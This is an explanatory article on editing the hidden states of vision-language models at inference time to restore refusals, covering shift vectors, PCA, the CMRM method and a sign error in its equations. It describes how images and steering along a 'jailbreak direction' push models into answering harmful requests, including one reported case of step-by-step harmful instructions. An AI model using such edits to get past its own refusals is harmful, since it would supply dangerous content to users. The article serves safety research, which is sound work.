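# Editing hidden states at inference time to restore safety: dataset-level and sample-level shift vectors

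## What does it mean to edit a model's hidden states?

A language model's hidden states are the temporary numbers it computes as it turns a particular request into a response. Editing them means changing those numbers while the model runs, a practice also called activation steering or activation engineering. The model computes its hidden states using its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned and stay fixed once training ends. Editing hidden states leaves the weights unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, the usual way of changing a model's behaviour.

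Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can lose some of that tendency when someone attaches an image encoder or trains it further. If the loss appears as a measurable shift in the hidden states, subtracting that shift might restore the tendency to refuse without retraining. How well this works depends partly on how one measures the shift, and in particular on whether a single shift measured over many examples works for every input.

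### One request through a transformer

When a user sends the request "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also adds a chat template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's text ends and where the response should begin. The model, nearly always a transformer in this literature, then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

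These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer reads a token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector works as a running total to which every layer contributes. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Its attention part brings in information from the same token and the tokens before it; then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the two steps in a form equivalent to this one, which omits details such as normalisation:

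u = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁ of this token and of all earlier tokens)

hₗ = u + MLPₗ(u)

The vector hₗ is the token's hidden state, or activation, after layer l. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

A token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones, so the hidden state for "threatening" contains nothing about the neighbour. Only the last input token, usually part of the chat template, comes after the whole request, and the model computes the first token of its response from that token's hidden state. Researchers therefore usually read the last input token. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, give much the same reason for choosing it. The last input token is also convenient to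 edit, because every token generated afterwards can attend to the edited state. Some methods edit all token positions instead.

### Images, safety training and refusal

A vision-language model (VLM) combines a language model, called its backbone, with an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a series of feature vectors. In the common design, a small connecting network converts these features into vectors of the size the backbone takes as input. The VLM places them in one sequence with the text vectors, and the backbone processes the image vectors as if they were tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 used in many of this field's experiments, has the chat model Vicuna as its backbone.

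Developers usually train the encoder and the backbone separately, and the backbone's safety training usually involves only text. After the backbone has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it on example responses and often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences between responses supply the reward. They want the model to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Refusals often contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals of VLMs to a shift that the image causes in the backbone's hidden states.

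### Directions, and how to find them

A hidden state is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is a way of moving from one point towards another. Activation editing relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rely on a weaker version in their position paper on steering, *From Weights to Activations*. They assume that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for edits to work in practice, even if it does not hold for every concept, layer or model.

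As a simple example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the states (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless requests produce (1, 2) and (3, 0).

The difference of means is the average of one group minus the average of the other. The harmful states average (5, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). This vector has a direction and a length of 5, the distance between the two averages. Dividing the difference by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which keeps only the direction.

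Projection measures how far a state lies along a direction. It multiplies each entry of the state by the matching entry of the direction's unit vector and adds the results. With the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), the harmful state (4, 6) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. The other harmful state scores 6.8, and the harmless states score 2.2 and 1.8. Projecting a direction out of a state means subtracting the part of the state that lies along that direction. For (4, 6), subtracting 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which scores zero.

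A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the example, a probe with both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 6.5 sorts all four states correctly, since the entries sum to 10 in both harmful states and to 3 in both harmless ones. This probe's direction is (1, 1), whereas the difference of means is (3, 4), so a probe can sort states perfectly without pointing in the direction of the difference of means.

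Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. Researchers often apply it to differences between paired states, where it can miss a change that the pairs share. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Both include a move of 4 along the first axis. Standard PCA first subtracts the average, (4, 0), which removes this shared move and leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first component therefore points along the second axis, where the pairs disagree. Reversing the sign of one difference before the analysis fixes this, because the points (4, 3) and (−4, 3) vary only along the first axis. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, alternate the signs in this way when they extract directions for behaviours such as honesty. PCA also does not determine which end of the component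 is positive, and the component's length carries no information, so the researcher has to set the sign and length by other means.

### The edit itself

The basic edit is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the direction of the edit, and α is its strength. The model computes its remaining layers from h′ instead of h. With v = (3, 4) and α = 0.5, the harmless state (2, 1) moves to (3.5, 3), halfway to the average of the harmful states.

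Moving a state towards "harmful" makes a refusal more likely, because a safety-trained model refuses requests whose states lie there. The sign of an edit depends on what the researcher compared, so readers need to know which average was subtracted from the other to interpret the formula. Arditi and colleagues subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and add the result to induce refusal. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, subtract the average of unsafe examples from that of safe ones and move the state along that vector to get safer responses. Values of α are also hard to compare between papers, since some researchers scale v to length 1, some keep its natural length and some measure α in standard deviations.

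Adding a wanted direction is one use of the formula. The other is to remove an unwanted shift, and there the vector has a different origin. Suppose a request produces the state (5, 5) as text alone and (3, 6) when an image accompanies it. The shift s, defined as the state with the image minus the state without it, is (−2, 1). The edit is then

h′ = h − αs

and at α = 1 it returns the state to (5, 5). The arithmetic is the same as before with v = −s. What differs is the comparison behind the vector. A wanted direction comes from two kinds of request, harmful and harmless, and nothing in the formula marks the point at which to stop pushing. A shift comes from the same request under two conditions, and full removal has a definite target, namely the state the model would have had without the change. For a VLM that target is also a problem, because whatever the image legitimately told the model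 is part of the shift too.

### From steering sentiment to steering refusal

Methods for editing activations before 2023 ran an optimisation for each new vector or text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtraction can be enough. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations on a new input. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings, injected at the best layer, raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. In some settings the edits also made the text less fluent. On OPT, an open model from Meta, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluent text rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

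Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, independently used editing to improve truthfulness. They trained a probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) and edited only the heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. The probes were good for choosing which heads to edit but rather poor for choosing the direction of the edit. On LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, the unedited score for answers both true and informative was 30.5%. Editing along the probes' directions raised it to 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference of means and 31.2% for a random direction. Stronger edits eventually lowered the score, as more answers became "I have no comment".

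Zou and colleagues grouped such techniques under the name representation engineering and divided the work into reading concepts from hidden states and controlling behaviour by changing those states. Much of the later safety work relies on their distinction between "reading vectors" and "contrast vectors". A reading vector is estimated once from a set of examples and shifts the hidden states of every input in the same direction. A contrast vector is calculated for each input by running it under two opposed prompts and subtracting one set of hidden states from the other. They found the contrast vector significantly stronger, though it requires extra computation for each input.

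Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe *InferAligner* as the first of these methods built for refusing harmful requests. It takes the difference between the mean hidden states of a safety-trained model, Llama-2-Chat, on harmful and harmless prompts, and adds it to the hidden states of a related, less safe model. A gate applies the edit only when the less safe model's own hidden state projects far enough along a harmful direction. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on finance data, the share of harmful instructions that drew a harmful response fell from 38.4% to 0.0%, and accuracy on finance tasks stayed at 92.9%. The finance figures probably overstate the method's performance, because the harmful test instructions came from the same collection as the ones used to build the vector and the gate. The researchers also applied the method to LLaVA-1.5.

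Arditi and colleagues then reported that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depends on a single direction in each model. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for different kinds, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, each at a different token position. On this account, a model can comply with a request that its hidden states still represent as harmful,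 and an edit could use that information to restore refusal.

Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and say its changes are local and easy to reverse. They sort steering methods into three families, which subtract activations, learn an edit by optimisation, or pick features from a learned dictionary of activations. Methods for removing a shift belong to the first family. Their argument is conceptual, with no large comparison of methods, and they warn that an edit aimed at one behaviour can disturb others because representations overlap.

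The main weakness of these edits is that they are unreliable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that the same edit can work for one prompt and fail for another, and that the right strength also varies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) got mixed results when they tested contrastive activation addition, a version of the additive edit that averages over many pairs of examples, on three open models. It raised the share of harmful prompts handled safely from 72.4% to 87.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But on Qwen3-8B, with prompts that mixed several kinds of harm, the share fell from 83.3% to 81.7%, a difference of about ten prompts out of 628.

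### Two measures of safety

Most results in this field are one of two percentages, which papers do not always distinguish. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a response judged unsafe. Liu and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, as the judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, according to a stated rule or judge. A common rule is to search each response for stock refusal phrases.

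The ASR and the unsafe rate can differ on the same responses. If 70 of 100 responses to harmful requests contain "I'm sorry", a phrase-matching rule gives an ASR of 30%. But if 10 of the other 30 responses are harmless gibberish, and 5 of the 70 apologies go on to supply what the user asked for, a careful judge would count 20 + 5 unsafe responses, an unsafe rate of 25%. Arditi and colleagues report both a phrase-matching score and a judged safety score for this reason. A paper's ASR can also be an unsafe rate in the sense used here. In the InferAligner experiments, for example, ASR is the percentage of instructions that receive harmful responses, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge for the text models. Both measures count only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score a perfect zero on either.

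## Why does adding an image make a model less safe?

A VLM that refuses a harmful request as text will often answer it when a picture is attached, even if the picture has nothing to do with the request. Liu and colleagues measured this by giving models the same requests in five versions. Three versions paired the request with the original image, a blank image, or the original image with random noise added. The other two were text only, one with a caption in place of the image and one with just the request.

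Liu and colleagues tested three open VLMs from 2023, all with Vicuna as the backbone, on two sets of requests. The first, VLSafe, contains 1,110 malicious questions, each with a harmless image that the model does not need to answer the question. The second began as 390 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's safety training, collected from Reddit, Discord and other sources. The team dropped the prompts on two topics unrelated to safety and paired each of the remaining 330 with a related photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The table gives the unsafe rates in per cent.

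| Model and requests | Original image | Blank image | Noisy image | Caption | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak prompts | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 | 4.85 | 12.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, jailbreak prompts | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 | 1.82 | 3.03 |
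| ShareGPT4V, jailbreak prompts | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 | 8.33 | 10.23 |

On VLSafe, a blank image reduces LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety nearly as much as the real image does, and it reduces the 13B model's safety more than the real image does. Most of the effect therefore can't come from what the image shows.

The gap is much smaller on the jailbreak prompts, at about 9 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or roughly 29 of 330 prompts. It also depends on the baseline, because all three models were safer with a caption than with the bare prompt. Measured against the caption version, the gap for the same model is about 17 points. The 61.53% figure that opens many accounts of this problem is specific to VLSafe and is a poor guide to harmful requests in general.

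Liu and colleagues then plotted the last input token's hidden states after the top layer along their first two principal components. Text-only inputs and inputs with images formed clearly separate groups in all three models, and inputs with blank or noisy images fell on the same side as those with the original images. The separation was clearest on VLSafe, where the loss of safety was also largest. This is consistent with a harmful shift but is weak evidence for one, because PCA would separate any two kinds of input that differ enough, whether or not the difference has anything to do with refusal.

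### When the image carries the harm

In VLSafe, the text is harmful and the image is incidental. MM-SafetyBench, the other benchmark that most of this work relies on, can put the harmful content in the image instead. It has 1,680 questions in 13 categories of harm, each with three images: a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion, an image of the harmful key words, and a combination of the two. In one version of the benchmark, the text is harmless by itself because it mentions only "this product" or "this activity", which the image identifies. Another version keeps the harmful wording in the text.

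*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs on this benchmark. (This is a different group from the Zou and colleagues who wrote *Representation Engineering*.) LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 49.2% on text alone, 45.4% with generated pictures, 69.3% with written words in the image and 70.5% with both. Three of the five models had a lower ASR with generated pictures than with text alone, although the paper describes these pictures as causing a slight increase. The effect also varied widely by type of request. For illegal activity, the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 10.2% on text alone to 25.1% with a generated picture and 70.3% with written words. For malware, it fell from 59.6% to 18.8% with a generated picture but rose to 72.1% with written words.

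These scores come from searching replies for refusal phrases, so they can overstate the harm when a model misunderstands a vague question and gives a harmless reply.

### Does the image make a request look safe?

Zou and colleagues proposed a more specific account of the shift, in which the image moves a harmful request's hidden state towards those of safe requests, so the model treats the request as harmless and answers it. They call this safety perception distortion.

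To test it, they made a text version of each image request by keeping the wording and replacing the image with a caption written by a VLM. They then trained a linear probe at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. On text, the probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on image inputs reached only about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on text and tested on images reached about 60%, and most of their errors were unsafe requests classed as safe. They misclassified about 70% of the unsafe requests but only about 5% of the safe ones.

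The last result supports the claim that images push states towards "safe". The 65% result suggests that images also make safe and unsafe requests harder to separate. If an image moved every state by the same vector, the two groups would stay as far apart as before, and a probe retrained on image inputs would do as well as one trained on text. The retrained probe did much worse, so images must move different requests differently or blur the distinction in some other way. Subtracting one fixed vector could undo the average move but could not separate the two groups again.

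Zou and colleagues also measured how closely the image-induced shift aligns with the safety direction, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the two-number example from the previous section, the unsafe requests averaged (5, 5) and the safe ones (2, 1), so the safety direction, safe minus unsafe, is (−3, −4). The image caused a shift of (−2, 1), so the cosine is 2 / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.18, which means the shift points only slightly towards "safe".

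In the real experiment, researchers sorted the unsafe image requests by outcome and averaged the shift within each group. The cosine was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's safety training and below 0.2 for requests the model refused. Blank images also gave a positive cosine, although they contain nothing that could look safe or unsafe.

The paper presents this as a positive correlation between the cosine and the ASR. However, the correlation rests on only four groups, and two of them have ASRs of 100% and 0% because the researchers sorted them by outcome. Sorting by outcome also can't establish a cause. The model generates its response from these hidden states, so the states that lead to refusals must differ somehow from those that lead to answers. The requests in the two groups also differ, and milder requests might both look safer and get more answers, even if the image-induced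 shift contributes nothing. Showing a cause requires changing the shift while keeping the request fixed.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They argue instead that the model still recognises the harm, but the image stops this recognition from triggering a refusal. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' 2025 finding, mentioned earlier, that language models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

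They raise two objections to the evidence for misperception, which comes from requests with harmless text. First, if someone rewords a request and adds an image, the new wording might be what gets it past the model. Second, a picture can convey a bomb more easily than fraud, so the model may sometimes have no visible harm to recognise. The first objection applies little to the probes of Zou and colleagues, whose text and image versions use the same wording. The second is more serious, because a caption may spell out what the model failed to see in the picture.

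Wei and colleagues therefore kept the text openly harmful. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first principal component of the hidden states separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the second separated refused requests from answered ones. Linear probes sorted the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers, far better than the 65% in the earlier experiment. The probes may have partly relied on differences in style, because the harmless examples came from a general instruction dataset and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks. The split between refused and answered requests is more convincing, since both came from the same benchmarks.

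Their other evidence for recognition is that many harmful answers contain safety warnings. They detected these with a list of phrases, but some of the phrases, such as "it is essential to", appear in almost any set of instructions. In the paper's own example, that phrase introduces harmful advice. Some answers do contain real warnings, but the counts are probably too high.

The evidence on causes is better. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction as the mean hidden state of answered harmful requests minus the mean of refused ones, scaled to length 1. They call the part of an image's shift that lies along this direction the jailbreak-related shift. When they moved the states of refused requests along the direction, the model gave harmful answers to between 67.7% and 80.1% of those requests. Removing the jailbreak-related shift lowered the attack success rate (ASR), and removing more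 of it lowered the ASR further. These edits show that the direction affects refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they don't show that images normally weaken refusal by shifting states along it.

A second experiment used HADES, a benchmark of 750 harmful prompts with five generated pictures for each. Wei and colleagues ranked the five pictures by how closely they matched the text. Closer matches produced larger jailbreak-related shifts and a higher ASR. Every rank contained the same prompts, so differences in how harmful the requests were can't explain the result. They also covered pictures with varying amounts of noise, and both the shift and the ASR rose as more of the harmful content became visible. Image content therefore adds to the effect that even a blank image has.

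### Where the shift comes from

Researchers also disagree about why images disturb the model. Zong and colleagues, who built the safety dataset VLGuard, suggested in 2024 that the examples used to teach a model about images contain some harmful content, and that training on them makes the backbone forget part of its safety training.

Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause, because a VLM can remain almost as safe on text as its original language model. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared three VLMs with their original language models on 20,531 toxic images and matching captions. Mistral-7B refused 52.46% of the captions about guns. LLaVA-1.6, the VLM built from it through visual training, refused 51.94% of those captions but only 1.95% of the matching images. Across all three models and seven kinds of content,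 refusals of text never fell by more than 3 percentage points, and no model refused more than 6% of the images in any category.

The image figures need some caution because the task was to describe pictures of things like knives, alcohol and cigarettes, which a model often has no good reason to refuse. The text comparison is still strong evidence that forgetting is not the main cause, as is the 1.91% unsafe rate that Liu and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone. But forgetting may contribute, since Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) found in *ETA* that visual training weakened safety somewhat even without an image in the input.

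Xu and colleagues blame poor matching between images and text inside the model. To find the layers that trigger refusal, they turned each layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next word, which a model normally does only after its last layer, and found the first layer where the probability of an apology word rose most in relative terms. At these layers, the last token also paid most attention to the toxic words, and hiding those words there reduced refusals more than hiding them elsewhere. The hidden states of images and their captions were not very similar at these layers. Adding the caption's average hidden state to each image token increased refusals of toxic images, most of all at the same layers.

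This experiment is ambiguous because adding the caption's state may bring the image closer to the matching text, as Xu and colleagues intend, but it also gives the model a description of the harm in a form it can already refuse. Poor matching also does not easily explain why blank images raise the unsafe rate, since they have no harmful content for the model to misread.

Ding and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers blank images. During safety training, a language model sees only the token vectors of a fixed vocabulary. An image encoder can produce vectors anywhere in the space, including regions safety training never covered. To test this, they replaced each image vector with the nearest token vector from the vocabulary. On a random sample of 100 VLSafe requests, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 78% to 40%. On SPA-VL, another safety benchmark, it fell from 46.04% to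 39.25%. The rate fell on both sets for all four models they tested.

The replacement also discards visual detail and can turn an offensive picture into a string of offensive words, which may prompt a refusal. This is less of a problem on VLSafe, where the images are harmless, but 40% of responses there remained unsafe, so unfamiliar vectors are at most part of the explanation. The unfamiliar-vector and matching accounts may also be compatible with the shift account, because both describe what happens at the image tokens, and a disturbance there could produce the shift that other researchers measure at the last token.

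### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that had little or no safety training on images. Some later models resist the same attacks much better. When Wei and colleagues combined openly harmful HADES prompts with pictures and written key words, the attack success rate was 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, an Alibaba model from 2024.

The problem persists. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that refusals of unsafe MM-SafetyBench requests fell by an average of 31.61% across four open VLMs when the requests moved from text to images. LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the image requests, while the other two refused about half. The researchers checked 972 pairs to see whether the image versions had become vaguer. They concluded that the models understood the harmful intent but failed to refuse, which supports Wei and colleagues over Zou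 and colleagues.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni, three newer models that also accept audio and video. On image requests from one benchmark, all three had an attack success rate (ASR) between 82% and 87%. The paper measured a drift vector, which is the mean hidden state of requests in other media minus the mean for the same requests as text. It also measured a refusal direction, which is the mean hidden state of harmful texts that the model refused minus the mean for those it answered. The further inputs had drifted, the harder it was to separate refused from answered requests along the refusal direction, and the higher the ASR.

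They then removed any part of the drift vector that lay along the refusal direction and subtracted the remainder from the model's hidden states. The ASR generally fell, even though the edit was perpendicular to the refusal direction and so could not push the state towards refusal at the layer where they applied it. The move towards refusal appeared in later layers and was much stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The model seems to regain some of its own ability to respond to harm once part of the drift is gone. The result also means that the damaging part of the shift need not lie along a safety or refusal direction, contrary to what the account of Zou and colleagues implies.

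*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found what looks like a shift in the opposite direction, towards refusal. It compared the hidden states of images with a refusal direction taken from text in three 2025 models, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5. The shift appeared regardless of what the images showed, most clearly in Gemma 3, so the refusal direction barely separated safe images from unsafe ones. Subtracting the average state for randomly coloured images, which have no meaning, restored much of the separation.

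The two results do not directly contradict each other. D'Incà and colleagues asked the models to caption images, without a harmful text request, and measured where the states lay. Zou and colleagues measured how far a state moved when an image replaced its caption. Both groups found that images add a component that is unrelated to the danger of the request and hides the difference between safe and unsafe inputs. The direction of that component may well depend on the model and the task, so an edit designed to undo a move towards "safe" in LLaVA-1.5 could push the states the wrong way in a newer VLM.

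## How is a shift vector estimated and removed?

Removing an image's whole shift would also remove the information the model gets from the image, so a useful edit has to remove only the part of the shift that weakens refusals.

Liu and colleagues try to separate the two with a picture that shows nothing. They call their method Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM).

### Measuring the shift with an empty picture

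CMRM compares three hidden states of the last input token. All three come from the same layer and the same text. The state h_o comes from the request with its original image, h_c from the request with a meaningless image, and h_t from the text alone. Liu and colleagues assume that the original state is an ideal state plus some share of the shift that a meaningless image causes:

h_o = h* + α(h_c − h_t)

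The ideal state h* is the hidden state of a hypothetical VLM that processes the image's content without the side effects of having an image in its input. The bracketed term is a shift as defined earlier, the state with an image minus the state without one. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that shift present in h_o. The equation's form follows 2024 work by Favero and colleagues on stopping VLMs from describing things that are not in the picture.

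Moving the bracket to the other side gives the edit:

h* = h_o − α(h_c − h_t) = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Suppose the text alone gives the state (1, 0), the meaningless image gives (5, 1) and the original image gives (6, 3). The meaningless image has moved the state by (4, 1). At α = 1, the edit gives (6, 3) + (−4, −1) = (2, 2). This is (1, 2) away from the text state, which is also the difference between the original image's state and the meaningless image's state. So at α = 1 the formula is the same as

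h* = h_t + (h_o − h_c)

or the text state plus whatever the real picture adds to an empty one.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, measure the shift with the real image, as h_o − h_t. In the example, this shift is (5, 3). Subtracting all of it would leave only the text state, (1, 0), so they remove only the part that lies along their jailbreak direction.

CMRM assumes that a meaningless image reproduces the harmful part of the shift and none of the useful content. The first half of this assumption is reasonable for VLSafe, where a blank image raised the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly as much as the original image did. It is weaker when the image itself is harmful, because whatever the harmful content adds is then part of h_o − h_c, which the edit is designed to keep.

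Even a blank white picture conveys that an image is present and that it is white, and the edit removes some of that information. The loss probably matters little for questions about photographs, but it could matter when a user asks whether they attached an image.

The equation also assumes that the two effects add up, so that an empty picture moves the state in the same direction as the side effects of a real one. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe h*, and for any value of α, some h* makes the equation true. They can judge the edit only by what the model writes afterward.

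Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the meaningless image is blank or random noise, and the choice can affect the results. *Two Birds, One Projection* (Han, Seol and colleagues, 2026) compared the options for a related method that starts from the same equation, using MM-SafetyBench and LLaVA-1.6-7B, a VLM from January 2024. With blank images, the edit lowered the unsafe rate (which the paper calls the attack success rate) from 38.86% to 5.09%, but with two kinds of noise it lowered the rate only to about 10%. The 13B version showed the same pattern, with rates of 2.56% for blank images and between 6% and 7% for noise.

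### One vector for each request

Liu and colleagues estimate the shift in two ways. The sample-level version follows the derivation directly and repeats these steps for every request:

1. Run the model on the text alone and record the last input token's state after every layer (h_t).
2. Run the model on the text with a meaningless image and record the same states (h_c).
3. At each layer, compute v = h_t − h_c.
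4. Run the model on the text with the original image, add αv to the last input token's state at each layer, and generate the response.

This version needs no anchor dataset, and the software can discard the vectors once the response is finished. However, each request requires two extra forward passes. These passes process the prompt without generating text, so they take less compute than generating two extra responses. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vectors for one request contain 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000, far fewer than the model's 7 billion weights.

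### One vector for a whole dataset

The dataset-level version does most of its work in advance:

1. Choose an anchor dataset of N requests.
2. Run each request twice, once as text alone and once with a meaningless image, and record the last input token's states.
3. At each layer, compute the N differences h_t − h_c.
4. Apply PCA to the N differences at each layer and keep the first principal component as v.
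5. Store one v for each layer.

When a user sends a request, the model runs once with the original image, and the software adds the stored αv at each layer. The method needs 2N forward passes in advance but no extra passes per request.

For their anchor dataset, Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of VLSafe (222 requests) and a fifth of the jailbreak prompts (66 requests). They also added examples from LLaVA-Bench-COCO, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, but don't state how many. At two passes per request, the preparation took at least 576 passes.

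On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B took an average of 1.13 seconds per request without an edit, 1.38 seconds with the dataset-level edit and 1.42 seconds with the sample-level edit. The 0.25-second increase from the dataset-level edit is odd, since adding a stored vector should take almost no time. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, requests took longer with the dataset-level edit (5.89 seconds) than with the sample-level edit (5.77 seconds). The edits change how long the responses are, so the timings probably reflect response length as well as the time the edits themselves take.

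The choice of anchor examples also affects the vector, even when the meaningless image stays the same. Han and colleagues estimated directions from three anchor sets and tested each on MM-SafetyBench, where the unsafe rate was about 39% without an edit. Anchors from MM-SafetyBench lowered the rate to 7.10%, and mixing them with harmless questions from MME, a general test of image understanding, lowered it to 5.09%. Harmless questions alone lowered it only to 36.54%. Han and colleagues take these results as evidence that the same shift harms both safety and general ability, but the drop of about two points with harmless questions alone suggests that the shift measured on them has little to do with refusal.

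### The sign error in CMRM's equations

There is a contradiction in the published equations. Liu and colleagues derive the correction as h_o + α(h_t − h_c) in their equation 3. In equation 5 they define the sample-level vector as v = h_t − h_c, as in the steps above. Then in equation 6 they write the edit as

h_aligned = h_o − v

Equation 6 subtracts the vector that equation 3 adds. In the example, equation 3 turns (6, 3) into (2, 2), whereas equation 6 turns it into (10, 4), further from the text state than before. The contradiction appears in both the October 2024 preprint and the version published in July 2025.

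Equation 3 is almost certainly the intended one. The text below it says that the difference is added back to h_o to pull the state towards the language model's states. The plots show the edited states moving closer to the text states, and the unsafe rates fall, which would be surprising if the edit doubled the shift.

Han and colleagues also describe CMRM as steering against the shift. In one experiment, they kept CMRM's default settings but steered LLaVA-1.6-7B along the shift instead. The model's refusals weakened, and it began to answer harmful requests with step-by-step instructions. It also got worse at harmless yes-or-no questions about images. The share it wrongly answered "no" rose from 15% to as much as 100% as the edit got stronger. Random noise of the same size did much less damage. Implementing equation 6 literally for the sample-level version would therefore probably make the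 model less safe.

Code could settle the matter, but Liu and colleagues only promise to release theirs, and no repository of theirs appears to be public.

For the dataset-level version, the minus sign can be correct, because a principal component's sign is arbitrary. If the software returns a vector that points from the text states towards the image states, subtracting it is correct. The dot product of the component with the average of the differences h_t − h_c shows which way the component points. If it is positive, the component points towards the text states and the edit should add it; otherwise, the edit should subtract it.

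### Why a principal component is not an average

A principal component differs from an average shift even when its sign is correct. Its length is 1 however large the shifts are, and standard PCA starts with centring, which subtracts the average shift that the edit is supposed to remove.

Suppose three anchor requests give the differences h_t − h_c = (−4, 1), (−4, −1) and (−4, 0). Removing the meaningless image moves each state by −4 along the first axis and by at most 1 in either direction along the second. The table shows three ways of summarising these differences and what each does to the state (6, 3) at α = 1.

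| Estimate | Vector v | State after adding v |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−4, 0) | (2, 3) |
| First component without centring | (−1, 0) or (1, 0) | (5, 3) or (7, 3) |
| First component with centring | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | (6, 4) or (6, 2) |

Centring leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), which vary only along the second axis, so the component PCA finds misses the shift completely. Without centring, PCA finds the correct axis, but the edit moves the state by 1 instead of 4 and may move it in the wrong direction.

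The relationship between the three estimates is easier to see in a formula. Let dᵢ be the difference for request i, d̄ the mean of the N differences, and u a vector of length 1. PCA without centring chooses the u that makes the sum of the squared projections, Σ(dᵢ · u)², as large as possible. This sum has two parts:

Σ(dᵢ · u)² = N(d̄ · u)² + Σ((dᵢ − d̄) · u)²

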